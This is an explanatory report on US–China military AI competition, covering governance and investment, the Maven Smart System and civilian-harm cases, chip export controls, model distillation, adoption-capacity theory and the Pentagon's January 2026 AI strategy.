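# Governance and investment in military AI competition between states

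## What governance, investment and advantage mean in military AI

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and intelligence agencies. Much of it sorts drone video, forecasts engine failures, plans supply routes or searches networks for weaknesses. Some of it guides weapons. The main competitors are the United States and China. Both governments spend heavily on the technology and write policy about it, including orders to adopt it faster and promises of restraint.

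It is hard to say whether investment or governance does more to decide which state gains a military advantage from AI, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because the terms are loosely defined. "Governance", for example, covers both a minister telling units to buy AI faster and a diplomat negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, though their aims are nearly opposite. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) faced a similar difficulty in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, which compared the United States and China in AI generally. They found the United States ahead in semiconductors and neither country ahead overall in data, and they thought researchers shared algorithms too openly for anyone to keep a lasting lead in them. They concluded that no single formula could identify a winner. Their figures are now out of date, but advantage in AI is still hard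 to judge.

### Three kinds of policy

Enabling policy covers the rules and orders a state uses to try to make its own forces adopt AI faster, such as changes to buying, data access and approval. In January 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told its AI office to get new commercial models to its forces within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026).

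A commitment of restraint is a national or international rule or promise that limits how a state builds or uses military AI. One example is the Pentagon's policy that humans must select all targets, which Defense One (2026) cited in its coverage of the 2026 US war with Iran.

Denial policy limits a rival's access to inputs, mainly through export controls on advanced chips. In an early case, the United States sanctioned the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in October 2018. The company lost vital equipment and, according to Imbrie and colleagues, virtually had to halt production.

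People who complain that governance slows a military down usually mean governance that restrains it. The complaint doesn't apply to orders to move faster or to measures that slow a rival. In practice, documents mix these kinds of governance. The January 2026 strategy also contains an instruction to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so an enabling order removes limits that companies had placed on their own models. In Congress, committee versions of the fiscal 2026 defence bill combined speed with control by directing the department to integrate commercial AI and to develop governance frameworks for it, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a paper from a research institute at the US National Defense University.

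### Where the money goes

Defence budgets are the most visible part of investment. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for two connected programmes, the Joint Fires Network and the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven is the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting.

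Private capital is far larger. In its January strategy, the department counts on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that American companies are investing in AI, mostly for commercial reasons. A military can buy the results without having paid for the research. Public and private money are harder to separate in China, because government guidance funds combine state support with venture capital.

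Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is one area where private wealth does not translate well into military strength. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. It wants Congress to fund government-owned centres instead (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

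The rest is software, which covers the interfaces, data connections and licences people need to use a model. Maven's main supplier is Palantir, a data integration company, under a contract whose ceiling passed $1 billion in 2025.

Having plenty of one input does not make up for a shortage of another. By August 2024, Maven had begun to slow down because it had many more users but still had only its 2017 level of compute. Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handled Maven's image analysis, described the problem at a conference. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency has since acquired enough computing power to keep up.

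### Tools that advise and weapons that choose

A decision-support system, such as Maven, gathers information, sorts it and suggests what to do, and a person then decides. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target on a live feed. The Maven Smart System places that detection on a map with radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. According to CSIS's account of the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then picks a detected target, compares the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects, all in one interface.

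Once activated, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a further human decision. States have not agreed on an exact definition, and few weapons fit a strict one. One that comes close is a loitering munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it.

The two are harder to separate than they seem. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 with them. Commanders still make the final call, but Manson warns that their ability to cross-check is quietly eroding (GZERO Media, 2026). Someone who approves a recommendation without time to examine it still has the authority to decide, but has less real control over the decision.

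Test and evaluation means checking, before and after fielding, that a system works reliably and within its limits. For an image-recognition model, testers might run it on footage it has never processed, compare its labels with those of trained analysts, and repeat the test in rain, smoke and darkness. They would need to redo much of this whenever the developer updates the model. Such testing keeps bad systems out and gives commanders a reason to rely on good ones, so it can serve both restraint and adoption. The January strategy, however, lists it among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, judges that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI "remain untested".

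### Four levels of advantage

A state can be ahead in the quality of its models, the number of systems it has fielded, the number of its people who use them skilfully, or its results in war. Strictly speaking, military AI advantage is a lead over a rival in what AI lets forces do. A better model or a bigger budget is at most a step towards that lead, and Maven's history shows how far short of it such steps can fall.

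NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits the agency's Maven work with bringing models up to or beyond human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. These figures are too old to establish how good the models are now, but the drop in bad conditions still matters because an enemy can choose when to move and can hide what it moves. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

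**More fielded systems.** A good model also has to run on the networks soldiers use. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its model Claude supplied Maven's language functions. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over contract terms, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. American companies had other leading models to offer, but the department's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, explained that it could not simply turn them on because integrating them with classified systems takes a lot of work. A country can therefore lead in AI models and still have trouble replacing the one in its main targeting platform.

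The Maven platform has spread quickly. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, but the number of accounts does not show how many people use the system skilfully, and half of those users had joined within nine months. Exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence of skill. Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The result is impressive, but it comes from exercises by a unit that had made the system a focus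 of its training, so the 50,000 newer users may not work at that standard.

**Better results in war.** US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with Maven's help, which CSIS considers ten times what was possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. These figures measure output and don't show whether the targets were the right ones or whether hitting them brought the war's aims closer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised the pace and in the same talk asked whether American supply chains could support it for months or years.

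On 28 February, the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 170 people died, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the change, but nobody had recorded it in the database, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

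Observers disagree about how much AI is to blame for the Minab school strike. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified civilians in 2021. Officials interviewed by Bloomberg cited the outdated database record, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so the division of blame remains uncertain. The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since a faster process leaves less time to catch an old error in the data. Better image recognition alone would not have corrected the database.

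An older case shows even more clearly that a correct detection does not guarantee a good result. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. Maven had done its task of finding a vehicle, but that did not establish whether the men inside posed a threat.

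Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). At the old rate of deaths per strike, the extra strikes alone would account for about two-thirds of the increase in deaths. Maven may have had little to do with the rest. Strikes in part of Somalia had previously had to meet a standard of near certainty, but Trump declared that part an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore don't show that Maven increased civilian deaths, but they also don't support the claim that it made strikes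 safer for civilians.

### Arms races and ordinary modernisation

In an arms race, two or more states build up or improve their weapons in response to one another, each trying to stay ahead. One way to distinguish this from routine replacement of ageing equipment is to ask what a state would buy if its rival stopped. A navy would still replace worn-out ships, but Britain and Germany, which built battleships against each other before 1914, would have had far less reason to continue.

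States can end up in an arms race without wanting one. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so the second state arms itself in response. The first state then sees that response as a threat.

Military AI fits this pattern only in part. The January 2026 strategy explicitly describes military AI as a race, yet much of the money behind the technology comes from companies that would build AI even without a foreign military to compete against. Software is also hard to assess from outside. Satellite images can show a shipyard, but not how accurate a targeting model is or how many officers know how to use it. Each side therefore has to estimate the other's strength, and cautious planners will err on the high side.

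The present competition took shape in 2017. In April the Pentagon set up Project Maven, and in July China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Google, Maven's first major technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China. In January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran began, the Pentagon ordered its forces to become "AI-first". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted this as the third such strategy in four years, so the push for faster adoption was already under way.

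There are four competing views on what decides the outcome of military AI competition. One is that money decides it, because whoever can pay for the most chips and the best models will have the stronger forces. Another is that the outcome depends mainly on adoption capacity, a military's ability to buy, test, field and learn to use new technology, because rivals can often get similar tools. Advocates of restraint argue that limits on military AI are worth the loss of speed because they prevent failures and make escalation less likely. Critics of the race frame, which describes military AI as a contest where the faster side wins and delay is the main danger, argue that this description distorts the choice between speed and safety.

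## The case that money, chips and models decide

The view that spending decides starts from the high cost of the best AI models. It rests on four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. A state with more public and private money gets more compute and more of the engineers who know how to use it.
2. More compute and better engineers produce better models.
3. Better models make better military systems, because a targeting platform or a cyber unit with a stronger model does more in less time.
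4. The side with better systems wins, especially if the same wealth also buys it more machines.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that military predominance "is a derivative of AI model supremacy", but adds that access to the best models is necessary but not sufficient, since forces still have to integrate, test and field them. Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, calls great-power competitions "fundamentally technological contests". Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made the same argument when the Department of War released its latest budget, complaining that earlier administrations "underinvested in our military while our enemies grew stronger".

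The first two claims are fairly secure. According to Elbaum, training a frontier model from scratch takes trillions of pieces of data and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute. Running the model also takes compute, as Maven's users found when the system slowed down in 2024. Even people who doubt that a lead in models will last accept this. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute, thinks AI's core ideas spread too fast for anyone to own them, but adds, "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen."

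By that measure the United States should be far ahead. Dotterrer counts more than 4,000 American data centres against roughly 400 in China, and estimates that the largest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The spending ratio is the better guide, because a count of data centres reveals little about the chips inside them.

### What the United States wants to spend

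For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion, up from $1.01 trillion the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of this, $1.1 trillion would come from the regular annual budget. The Pentagon wanted the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass certain budget measures by simple majority. Most of the new money for AI and drones was in that part of the request. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion under the heading of next-generation technology and autonomy, divided as follows:

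| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing | 46.0 |
| Buying drones | 16.9 |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Getting autonomous systems to work together | 4.5 |
| People and training for autonomous units | 4.3 |
| AI-enabled deterrence (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Extra money for the AI strategy's lead projects | 0.5 |

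The computing money would pay for shared centres in the United States and abroad, and for containers of hardware for use in the field. These would replace the scattered clusters of chips that different offices bought as they needed them. Much of the drone money was meant for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaces an earlier drone programme called Replicator, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to Trimble, in *Debrief*. The Pentagon wanted to give it $54.6 billion, more than 240 times as much. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, which brings the total for drones and counter-drone technology to over $74 billion.

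Congress has been much less generous. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) reports that by August, three of the four defence committees had written their bills and none had funded any of the $350 billion. Republicans were working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used in Iran. The fourth committee, Senate Appropriations, published its bill later. Its *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, about 5% of what the Pentagon wanted for the group.

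The Pentagon may find some of the difference elsewhere. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June that if the $350 billion failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones (Smith 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). House Appropriations Committee Democrats complain that the House bill lets Hegseth cut $1 billion across the department on the assumption that AI tools will save that much.

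### How much of the budget is AI

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Washington think tank CNAS, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that AI made up about 1% of the US defence budget. He was citing Bloomberg journalists, who had gone through the budget a couple of years earlier because the Pentagon had no good answer. "That's not even a priority," Scharre said, and named the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter as the real priority.

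The fiscal 2027 request would change that. It includes $48.9 billion for computing and AI projects, which is 3.4% of the total and more than twice the $21.4 billion that the Congressional Research Service lists for the F-35. But nearly all of the AI increase depends on money that the committees left out. If Congress leaves it out too, Scharre's description of the Pentagon's priorities will probably hold for at least another year.

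No agreed boundary separates AI from other spending, so almost any percentage can be disputed. Adding the drone lines would raise the share to about 7%, but a drone that a soldier steers by radio may contain no AI. Pentagon officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the drone money was going into existing systems. MeriTalk's total of $58.5 billion for AI includes joint command and control, the networks that link sensors to commanders. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives a much lower figure because it covers only supercomputers and the infrastructure that powers them.

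AI spending is no easier to measure from contracts. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched federal contracts for descriptions that mention AI. The Defense Department contracts they found had a potential value of $90.7 billion, up from $4.3 billion in their 2024 count. Yet the whole federal government had obligated only $7.2 billion, because potential value includes orders that agencies may never place. A keyword search also counts the full value of a large contract that mentions AI once, and misses an image-recognition contract that doesn't use the term.

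### What China spends

Estimates of Chinese spending are even less certain, including those for the total defence budget. China announced a budget of about $277 billion for 2026, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, but its actual spending is higher. For 2024, the official figure was $232 billion, while some analysts claimed the true figure was $700 billion. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) puts it at $471 billion, about 36% of comparable American spending.

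The disagreement is partly about which off-budget items to include and partly about prices. A Chinese soldier or warship costs less than an American one, so converting yuan into dollars at the market rate understates what China gets for its money. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, which compares what each currency buys at home. But this requires price data, and Beijing doesn't publish detailed costs for military goods. Fravel and colleagues used separate rates for different sectors, which made their estimate about 1.4 times what the market exchange rate would give.

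The most careful public estimate of China's military AI spending dates from 2021. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied contracts published by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems, a figure it described as a minimum. According to an analysis in Breaking Defense (2021), the United States and China were spending about the same on military AI, in the low billions of dollars each. We cannot use either estimate to compare China's spending with the American request for 2027.

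The boundary problem affects the Chinese figures too. CSET classed 1.9% of public PLA contracts from April to November 2020 as related to AI or autonomy. The analysis in Breaking Defense put the share above 5%, but it covered one more month, looked only at the main service branches and counted "intelligent" equipment. American figures for the same year also varied. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* cites studies that put the Pentagon's AI spending at $0.8–1.3 billion, with another $1.7–3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems.

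Unreliable spending figures can still be influential. A US Air Force general said in a 2018 speech that the Chinese government would be spending $70 billion on AI by 2020. The figure circulated widely in Washington and fed fears that the United States was losing, although its source was unknown, according to MIT Technology Review. CSET's estimates were far lower.

Comparing military budgets misses much of the investment on both sides, because civilian companies in China, like American labs, pay for most of the research themselves. In a 2025 report, CSET identified 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. State-owned enterprises and defence research institutes took eleven of the top fifteen places, but firms and universities outside the traditional defence sector also won contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul,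 examines thousands of tender documents and finds that the PLA sought AI for every domain of warfare.

### Chip controls as a test

Export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on whether hardware decides military AI competition. China has money and engineers, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to deny it the best chips. If the spending view is right, Chinese models should fall behind, and eventually Chinese forces should too.

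Under American export controls, chips above a performance threshold need a licence to go to China. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips, depends on American technology, so Washington claims authority over what it makes too. Scharre explains that a Chinese company can design its own powerful chip, but the rules forbid TSMC to manufacture it and send it back to China. He considers compute a "massive advantage" for the United States, provided that it enforces the controls and doesn't sell China the chips.

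In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI clusters ran mainly on chips of that generation, according to Dotterrer. China also has the electricity to run the chips it buys. It has more than twice the generating capacity of the United States and is adding capacity 15 times as fast.

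Chinese labs could also get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

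Moonshot expects to slow down sharply even though it already has the engineers, which is good evidence that access to chips determines how fast frontier models advance. But this is a forecast, and Moonshot would benefit if Washington relaxed the rule.

The experiment is also evidence about a commercial lab rather than the PLA. The controls would weaken the PLA only if it needed models that Chinese companies cannot build or run without American chips. Some uses may require such models, including large cyber operations and searches of huge volumes of intelligence, where a force might run thousands of copies of a strong model at once, but many uses do not. The PLA's purchases of systems based on free models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek accelerated during 2025, and at least one supplier runs mainly on hardware from Huawei, a Chinese company. Drones, ships and forward bases need small models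 that run on modest chips with little power, while the controls are aimed at the chips in large data centres. There is no public before-and-after measure of what PLA systems can do. The experiment therefore supports the link between chips and models much better than the link between models and military strength.

### How long a bought lead lasts

A lead in models can also shrink through distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A lab sends the teacher many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The lab doesn't need the teacher's code or internal settings, so the method works even on closed models. Elbaum argues that because the student needs much less data and compute, chip controls are not enough to preserve the American lead.

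Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's model Llama. The comparison understates the cost of distillation, because the Stanford team started with Llama itself and tuned it on answers from an OpenAI model. The $600 was in addition to what Meta had already spent. A lab that wants to distil a frontier model also needs a strong model of its own to start from, and training one still takes chips.

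In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters, November 2026). AI companies do commonly use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

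The second account seems more likely, because ideas also spread openly. Labs publish their methods, and some release models for anyone to download. DeepSeek had severely limited compute, but it combined techniques from Western research to build R1, its January 2025 model, which rivalled the best American systems, according to Dotterrer.

By 2026 the lead was small on most public measures. Elbaum cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard had shrunk from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, so it is a poor guide to performance on long or difficult tasks. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Dotterrer says the best downloadable models trail the best models overall by three months, and that frontier capabilities run on consumer hardware within a year.

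Elbaum's own remedy shows how far this weakens the spending view. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff inside AI companies and, when a model has a breakthrough capability, to get exclusive use of it for a period before the public release. Under this plan, American money would buy a head start that the Pentagon has to renew with each generation of models. Supporters of the spending view can reply that a lead of a few months will matter more if AI progress speeds up, but it would help only a military that could put a new model to use within those months.

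### Factories

The spending view also assumes that a rich state can buy more machines. Samuel Bresnick of CSET said in The Star's *The AI race* (2026) that China "seems to have a big advantage" in this respect as warfare changes, because it can manufacture much more military material, and quickly. It can build on its civilian industry, which includes DJI, the maker of most of the world's commercial drones. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution doubted that anyone was really confident of an American lead in military AI.

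Better models don't fully make up for a shortage of drones. A good model can help each drone find its target, so a force needs fewer of them. But those drones still need motors, batteries and airframes, and in a war that uses up cheap drones by the thousand, the side that can replace its losses can keep fighting.

The Pentagon's own budget request reflects the problem. It included $113.1 billion for the defence industrial base, more than for AI and drones together. Of that, $48.7 billion was for critical minerals, partly to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. The Pentagon's drone purchasing plan prioritises drones that existing industry can supply and replace.

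Money can build factories, but slowly. Companies invest in new production lines when they expect orders year after year, so the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for weapons with one-time funds. Congress had already provided one-time funds in July 2025, worth around $152 billion according to Forecast International. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money.

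## The case that the capacity to adopt AI decides

The United States and China can both get capable AI, so some analysts expect the advantage to go to the military that adopts it more effectively. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia's army was the first to work out how to use them together to move and mass its forces quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz uses this example to argue that the effect of a new technology depends more on how organisations use it than on the technology itself.

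### Two separate hurdles

Horowitz, a political scientist who later directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, argues in his adoption-capacity theory that a military adopting an innovation faces a financial hurdle and an organisational one. The financial hurdle depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market. Technologies that companies can sell to civilians spread quickly, whereas stealth, which is expensive and has only military uses, has stayed with a few states. The organisational hurdle depends on how much a military must change its idea of its main task and on whether the change threatens its highest-status members, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

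A military can be the first to develop a technology and still fail to make the best use of it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships, and its admirals at first wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could act as spotters for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare.

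For AI, both hurdles depend on the use. Training a complex model takes a lot of hardware, but running it takes much less, and software is easy to copy. Horowitz thought Project Maven, then a year old, would be fairly easy to adopt because a program that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten any high-status job. He thought swarms of cheap drones that replace piloted aircraft would be much harder to adopt. He blamed bureaucratic resistance for the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could autonomously take off from and land on an aircraft carrier.

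Horowitz argued that how fast AI spreads depends on which military uses matter most. If they stay close to commercial uses, rivals will catch up quickly and being first will bring little advantage. If they need secret defence research, or more compute than most countries can afford, the leaders will keep their lead, and his theory comes close to the spending view.

A common objection to theories of this kind is that they can explain any outcome after the fact. Horowitz accepts that this is a risk for arguments about military culture, since it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. Cost and disruption are easier to judge in advance. The theory does predict that militaries will quickly adopt AI tools that help people do their present jobs and be slow to adopt those that would displace them.

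### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about whole economies. His US Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), distinguished a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread inventions through everyday production. Analysts who looked only at invention overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and Ding thought analysts were making the same mistake with China. He divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those for innovation and those for diffusion. China's average world ranking was 13.8 on the innovation indicators, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 on the diffusion indicators, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

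*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the argument to armed forces. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and pays off fully only when other things change to suit it. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces took many decades to electrify, and how well they did it depended on the engineers, industry and infrastructure of the civilian economy. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but could not exploit electricity as Britain did. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

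Ding and Dafoe therefore disagree with Horowitz's first scenario, in which commercial technology spreads fast and narrows the gap between militaries. They expect slow, broad change that favours states with a stronger civilian base. Part of the disagreement is about what has to spread. Anyone can download a free AI model in an afternoon, but it takes years to build up skilled engineers, usable data and reliable networks.

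Ding's figures are a weak guide to the military balance today. He told the senators that his argument was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on military power. Most of his data came from 2017 to 2021, and his view that Chinese language models trailed by years is out of date. China's lag in diffusion could have outlasted its lag in models, but Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* ranks the United States only 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, against 61% for Singapore, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

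Paul Scharre of CNAS said in an 80,000 Hours interview that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", not an arms race. He assumed a gap of six to twelve months between the leading American and Chinese labs. He said the US military was "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adoption, perhaps ten, so a one-year lead in models "means nothing". He thought it was unclear which side was better at adoption.

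Scharre's estimate of five to ten years is an expert's impression, and it can't apply to access to models everywhere in the force. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that within months of the interview, US Central Command was using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. The estimate makes more sense as a judgement about how far the military has reorganised around AI. Scharre (2026) blames "sclerotic bureaucracies", slow acquisition and cultures that resist uncomfortable change.

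### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is an attempt to remove those obstacles by order. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that it drew on seven years of lessons from Maven and later AI projects. The strategy has seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
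| Agent Network | Use AI agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations with AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Move deterrence from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to all three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for office work |

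Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to show users a first result. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow these. Hegseth also made the 30-day target for delivering newly released models a primary criterion for buying them.

Under the data orders, Stanley's office can direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research, who can take the case to the deputy secretary. Hegseth also gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data. The department had first ordered such catalogues in May 2021, and the new deadline suggests that the first order was not enough.

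For other obstacles, the Department of War planned a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules not set by Congress, such as an internal approval step. The board cannot waive laws, including Congress's limits on how the department spends its money.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* welcomes this approach, because the Pentagon has usually failed at adopting technology rather than inventing it. It also identifies three risks. Wider data sharing gives spies and hackers more to target. The 30-day rule could deepen reliance on a few AI companies. The hardest problem is enforcement, since offices with reasons to resist may not comply.

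### What the Pentagon has delivered

GenAI.mil has spread fastest. It began with Google's Gemini, which staff could use for sensitive but unclassified data. By July it had almost 1.7 million users, more than half of the department's staff (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In May, an official in Stanley's office had promised more models within a few months (Federal News Network, 2026, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

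That was nearly eight months after Hegseth set the 30-day goal. The goal applies to each new release, so adding a supplier late does not strictly break it. But during those months, the portal offered no new models from OpenAI or xAI.

Swarm Forge is at a much earlier stage, and far from the swarms of thousands that Scharre imagines. In January, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, against a column of inflatable tanks. Officials called it the first "kinetic drone swarm" on American soil, according to the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for the defence industry. The Pentagon invited companies to join a larger test in March, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026), and chose 25 for an event planned for June, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge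 Initiative*.

A four-day hackathon in San Diego in June was due to help two other projects, Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. Stanley's office, then known as CDAO, wanted soldiers and technology companies to build working software there. In November the Pentagon renamed the office the "Super Intelligence Office" and left its programmes unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

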